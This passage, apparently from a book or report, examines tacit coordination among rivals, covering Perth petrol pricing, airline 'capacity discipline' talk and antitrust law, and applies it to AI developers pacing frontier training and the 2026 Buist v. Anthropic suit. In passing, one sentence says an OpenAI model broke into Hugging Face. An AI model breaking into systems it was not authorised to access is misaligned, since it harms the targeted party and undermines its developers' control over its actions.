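If another developer postpones a training run after Anthropic's delay, it may be following Anthropic or reacting to the same dangers. Economists have the same difficulty telling these explanations apart whenever rival companies do the same thing at the same time. Their best evidence of coordination comes from industries with many thousands of recorded decisions, where it seems to have raised profits at customers' expense.

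### Petrol prices in Perth

Since 2001, petrol stations in Perth, Western Australia, have had to send the government their next day's prices by 2 p.m. and keep to them for 24 hours. The government publishes the prices on a website, Fuelwatch, to help drivers find cheap petrol. Retailers therefore set their prices without seeing their rivals', but can look up every station's prices half an hour after the deadline.

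In *Learning to Coordinate*, Byrne and de Roos (2019) analysed 1.6 million daily petrol prices from 687 stations over 14 years. In each price cycle, a typical station raised its price by about 11 Australian cents a litre in one day, then cut it gradually until the next jump. Before 2009 the jumps came on various days and the cuts varied in size. By 2012 the big retailers nearly always raised prices on a Thursday, and most of their stations then cut them by exactly two cents a day.

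BP, the largest retailer, led the change in April 2009, when it began raising prices on Wednesdays and its rivals followed on Thursdays. In August, Caltex switched to Fridays and the other rivals did the same. BP kept to Wednesdays for four months, which made its petrol 10–15% more expensive than its rivals' for two days every week, before it gave up and the cycle broke down.

In March 2010 BP skipped its Wednesday price increase for one week and raised prices at 38 stations on the Thursday instead. The next week, Caltex, Woolworths and Coles began raising theirs on Thursdays. BP went back to raising prices first, on Wednesdays, but at only some of its stations, so that going first cost it less.

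About ten weeks later BP tried skipping Wednesday again. Caltex raised prices on Thursday anyway, but Woolworths and Coles waited until Friday, so BP resumed its lead. In the next two trials Woolworths and Coles moved on Thursday. BP stopped leading altogether in August 2012, and the Thursday increases continued without it.

The average margin between the pump price and the wholesale price in Perth rose from 4.9 cents a litre before March 2010 to 10.0 cents afterwards. Margins were also rising in other Australian cities, so Byrne and de Roos measured how much more they rose in Perth. The extra increase was between 1.0 and 3.5 cents, or 19% to 64%, depending on which years they included.

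Shared wholesale costs could explain why Perth's retailers raised prices together, but not why prices jumped on Thursdays or fell by exactly two cents. Byrne and de Roos also found that neither wholesale costs nor wider economic shocks predicted when BP would run its trials. They cannot rule out phone calls between the companies, but if the retailers had agreed on a plan by phone, it is odd that they took more than three years to carry it out and that two of them missed a step.

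Thursday and two cents are very simple focal points. The retailers could see every price, so they could have followed a more complicated rule. Byrne and de Roos suggest that companies prefer simple rules because they are easy to try out and it is obvious when someone breaks them.

The government's rule limiting Perth's petrol retailers to one price a day may also have helped them coordinate. In UNSW Business School's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, Byrne explains that the rule left them nothing to bargain over within the day. In Melbourne, which had no such limit, a dispute over timing lasted nearly five years. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes petrol retailers who used prices to make offers and counteroffers about how to share profits. Three years of bargaining, including several kinds of price war, produced no agreement until the leading companies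 changed how they set prices.

### Airlines and "capacity discipline"

US airlines may have signalled to each other in words rather than through prices, as petrol retailers did. Listed companies in the United States usually hold a conference call with analysts every quarter, and their rivals can read the transcripts. Airline executives often used these calls to praise "capacity discipline", meaning restraint in how many seats they offered. In 2015 news broke that the Department of Justice was investigating four big airlines for possible collusion over seats. Passengers filed a class action, which American Airlines and Southwest later settled.

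For *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2021) collected 520 earnings call transcripts from 11 airlines, covering late 2002 to 2016. They searched for "capacity discipline", then read another 248 transcripts that used related words and counted 105 of them as expressing the same idea. The idea came up in 41% of calls by "legacy" carriers, the older national airlines such as American, Delta and United, and in about 12% of calls by low-cost carriers.

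The researchers then looked at how many seats each airline offered on each route every month, adjusting for the airline's usual capacity on the route, its general plans that quarter and trends at both airports. When a route had at least two legacy carriers and all of them had talked about capacity discipline, airlines offered 2.0% fewer seats over the next three months. The reduction was 1.5% in a stricter analysis that also adjusted for exactly which airlines served the route.

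Legacy carriers averaged 11,758 seats each per month on a route, so 2% is about 240 seats. Average fares were about 0.6% higher, although this estimate is less certain.

An innocent explanation is that the executives expected weak demand and were telling investors so. If that were true, an airline that talked would have cut seats whatever its rivals said. Aryal and colleagues tested this by looking at routes where only some of the legacy carriers had talked.

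| Who talked about capacity discipline | Change in seats |
|---|---|
| Every legacy carrier on a shared route | 2.0% fewer |
| Only the airline itself | 1.7% more |
| All the legacy carriers but one | No clear change |
| All the airline's legacy rivals, but not the airline itself | No clear change |
| Legacy carriers with a route to themselves | No reduction |

The fourth row is evidence against another innocent explanation, that the airlines were sharing honest forecasts and each acted on what it learned. If so, an airline that heard gloomy forecasts from all its rivals would have cut seats even if it had said nothing itself. Instead, airlines cut seats only where all of them had spoken, as we would expect if each needed to hear from all the others before taking the risk.

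Low-cost carriers seldom talked about capacity discipline, yet they cut seats by 3.4% on routes where all the legacy carriers had talked about it. Weak demand on those routes could explain the cuts, but it would normally push fares down, and the low-cost carriers' fares rose.

Aryal and colleagues also checked whether seat numbers were already unusual in the month before all the carriers on a route counted as having talked. Seat numbers were about 0.7% higher than usual that month. The researchers took this as support for their method, but ideally the test would have found no difference, and a small part of the later fall may have been a return to normal.

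### Training runs are not petrol prices

BP could see by the afternoon whether its rivals had followed, and could respond the next day. An AI developer may not learn for months that a rival has slowed down, if it learns at all. The Perth retailers also had about 175 weekly rounds of pricing to practice on between April 2009 and August 2012. A developer that trained a new frontier model every three months would need more than 40 years to complete as many rounds.

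Developers have one advantage over the retailers because they can explain themselves in plain English. The law kept BP's executives from making their point in one sentence, so the company had to make it by overcharging on Wednesdays for four months.

The airlines resemble AI developers more closely, because they too saw their rivals' conduct late and imperfectly. Aryal and colleagues cite theoretical work by Awaya and Krishna showing that talk can sustain collusion in such conditions, even if it isn't binding and can't be verified directly. Each company compares what it hears with what it sees. Developers' statements about pacing could work the same way, but only if later evidence, such as an evaluator's report or a surprisingly good new model, could show that a statement was false.

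The airline tests also suggest how a researcher might tell whether AI developers are following one another or acting alike by coincidence. A developer that slows down purely because of danger should do so whenever it finds the danger, whatever its rivals have said or done, while one that is coordinating should slow down mainly after its rivals have spoken or acted.

There is far too little evidence to run this test now. Aryal and colleagues had about 842,000 observations, while very few pauses by frontier developers are on record. Some striking matches would also occur by chance. If five developers each delayed one training run a year, in months picked at random, there would be a 62% chance that at least two picked the same month.

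### Parallel conduct and agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it does not stop a company from watching and copying its rivals. If two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road each raise their prices because they expect the other to follow, neither has broken the law, even though drivers pay as much as if the owners had met and fixed the price. Byrne and de Roos, drawing on the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, note that the law targets direct communication more than the high prices that result from it.

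A plaintiff therefore has to show more than matching behaviour. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a case against telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because the facts alleged were just as consistent with each company deciding for itself. Courts look for additional evidence, which lawyers call "plus factors". Typical examples are a motive to collude, suspicious contacts between the companies, and conduct that would be against a company's own interest unless its rivals did the same.

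The last of these is a problem for anyone who wants to pace. In the pacing game, slowing down makes sense only for a company that is fairly sure its rival will slow down too. A court can see that confidence as the result of a secret deal, although game theory shows that shared background or a public signal could also produce it. A developer faces less legal risk if it has its own reason for a pause, as OpenAI did after its model broke into Hugging Face.

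An agreement does not have to be written or spoken. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas. The letter named all eight recipients, so each distributor knew that the others had received it. The Supreme Court held that knowing of the joint plan and going along with it was enough for an unlawful conspiracy. Naming the recipients created common knowledge among them, much as the cook's announcement did at the picnic.

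The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat an invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it settled such a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, which had used an earnings call to describe how it and its only rival might end a price war. The call was open to the public, but this did not protect the company.

European Union law is slightly broader because it covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a genuinely public announcement by one company is usually lawful, but rivals who keep answering one another's announcements may be working towards a common understanding. In 2016, 14 container shipping companies promised to change how they announced price increases after the Commission objected that the announcements let them test one another's intentions. EU law can also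 permit an agreement that restricts competition if it is necessary for a benefit that consumers share.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Six days after Amodei's September essay and his rivals' replies, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. According to *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), the plaintiffs are from Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

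The plaintiffs claim under section 1 that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. They argue that this makes a subscription worth less than it would have been (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). They are asking for triple damages, an order to stop the conduct and a jury trial.

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on press coverage and the executives' own public statements. It cites no leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Their argument is close to the reasoning in *Interstate Circuit*.

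The plaintiffs also cite the executives' remarks about antitrust law. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow government waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Stan, the plaintiffs argue that the companies understood they were coordinating, knew the legal risk and went ahead.

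Lehane's remark may matter more than the essay because it confirms direct contact between rivals. But contact about safety testing is different from an agreement on speed. Lehane also did not mention SpaceXAI.

In a passage quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court took a similar view in 1978, when it rejected a society of professional engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe work. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns about AI are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, agrees that AI "could kill us all", but he objects to letting profit-making companies control safety through private agreements.

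The defendants' reported moves have so far been procedural. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A judge refused to separate it from the case, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling does not decide whether there was an unlawful agreement.

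The companies have some obvious arguments on that question. The four leaders meant different things by slowing down, so it is hard to say what they agreed to. Google kept releasing new models, and Anthropic gave its own reasons for delaying a training run. The plaintiffs could reply that an agreement to limit output can be illegal even if the companies carry it out badly. To win damages, though, the plaintiffs would have to show that subscribers were worse off, which means estimating how good the chatbots would have been without the agreement.

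Whether tacit pacing is lawful may depend on what counts as an "agreement". Search Engine Journal's *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims* describes a recent case in which publishers argued that Google had in effect promised them search traffic in exchange for their content. Judge Amit Mehta found that they had only expected it, and wrote that "an expectation is not an agreement." The case concerned a company and its suppliers, not rivals, and the ruling does not bind the court in California. But two companies in the pacing game need only an expectation to pace together. If judges apply the same distinction to rivals, purely tacit pacing would be lawful. The question in *Buist* would then be whether an essay and three public replies went beyond tacit pacing.

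### The dispute over an exemption

Antitrust officials showed little sympathy for Amodei's request for a waiver. A legal analysis on Mondaq collects their reactions. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that leading companies might use safety rules to keep competitors out. His predecessor, Lina Khan, wrote that existing law already deals with dangerous products and contains no exception for AI.

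Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, also thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety, but he invited the developers to bring him specific concerns. The department is reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because it is already legal.

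The officials are partly answering a different question from Amodei's. Woodward pointed to a 2014 statement in which the FTC and the Justice Department reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks, such as malware signatures. Two AI developers could probably warn each other in the same way about a flaw in their models or about hackers misusing them.

But the 2014 statement did not cover competitively sensitive information such as prices, output or strategic plans. Release dates, training spending and the speed of development look much more like that kind of information than like a virus signature. Mondaq concludes that each company is free to set the pace of its own model development, but that a coordinated slowdown raises greater concerns.

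Guidance would also protect companies less than an exemption would. It describes what the agencies intend to do, and judges may find it persuasive, but it cannot stop customers or state governments from suing. *Buist* is a private lawsuit, so a favorable letter from the Justice Department would not have prevented it. Only Congress can create an exemption. It did something similar in a 2015 law that shielded certain exchanges of information about cyber threats from antitrust claims.

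In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of independent antitrust specialists whether competitors who slow down for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help, such as prompt "business review letters", in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. One specialist pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

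Another specialist on the panel rejected the idea that ordinary antitrust law can simply weigh safety against lost competition. The specialist argued that agencies lack the authority and expertise to do this, and that if safety can justify a restraint, other social goals might too. At least one respondent wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, and feared a slippery slope without it. Outside the panel, Hanley and Rao (2026) dismiss the industry's call for an exemption as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

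Both camps have a point, because they are considering different conduct. Existing law probably allows developers to share evidence of danger, and clearer guidance would reassure cautious lawyers. But the statements of Ferguson, Khan and Kanter offer no reassurance that developers could legally agree on how fast to develop, and guidance modelled on the 2014 statement would leave out that subject, which is the one they most need to discuss.

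### Which way the legal risk pushes

Antitrust law raises the cost of slowing down together but not of racing together. Suppose the risk of a lawsuit takes *L* off each company's payoff when both pace. Pacing in the pacing game is then worthwhile for A only when

(10 − *L*)*p* ≥ 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*)

which simplifies to *p* ≥ 4/(6 − *L*). If *L* is 1, A needs to be 80% sure of B instead of 67%, and if *L* is 2 it needs to be certain. Beyond that, even two companies that trust each other completely will race.

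Companies can lower their antitrust risk by saying less. A lawyer would advise a developer to decide alone, write down its safety reasons and avoid any promise that depends on what its rivals do. Conditional promises are the most useful for coordination, because a rival can expect its own restraint to be matched. They are also the easiest to portray as an offer to collude. The law therefore pushes developers towards tacit coordination, in which each company acts and leaves the others to draw their own conclusions.

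Perth's petrol retailers could coordinate without talking because every move was visible. AI developers can't see each other's training runs, so if they avoid talking about speed, they may not coordinate on it at all.

The lawsuit has not stopped the companies from cooperating. Eleven days after it began, executives from all four defendants signed the White House accord, and three of the four have continued to plan a joint standards body. Legal caution could be one reason the accord sets no limit on speed, although Trump's dislike of a slowdown is enough to explain it.

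Developers now also face legal pressure from the other side. In November, four non-profits asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. The non-profits argue that the companies are endangering the public in breach of the state's unfair competition law. If the suit makes racing more expensive, it could partly offset the effect of *Buist*.

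A court order or a statute would also avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the same rule have not conspired. The waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose before companies use new models for AI research would work this way. Each developer would know that the others were subject to it, and none would have to make an offer.
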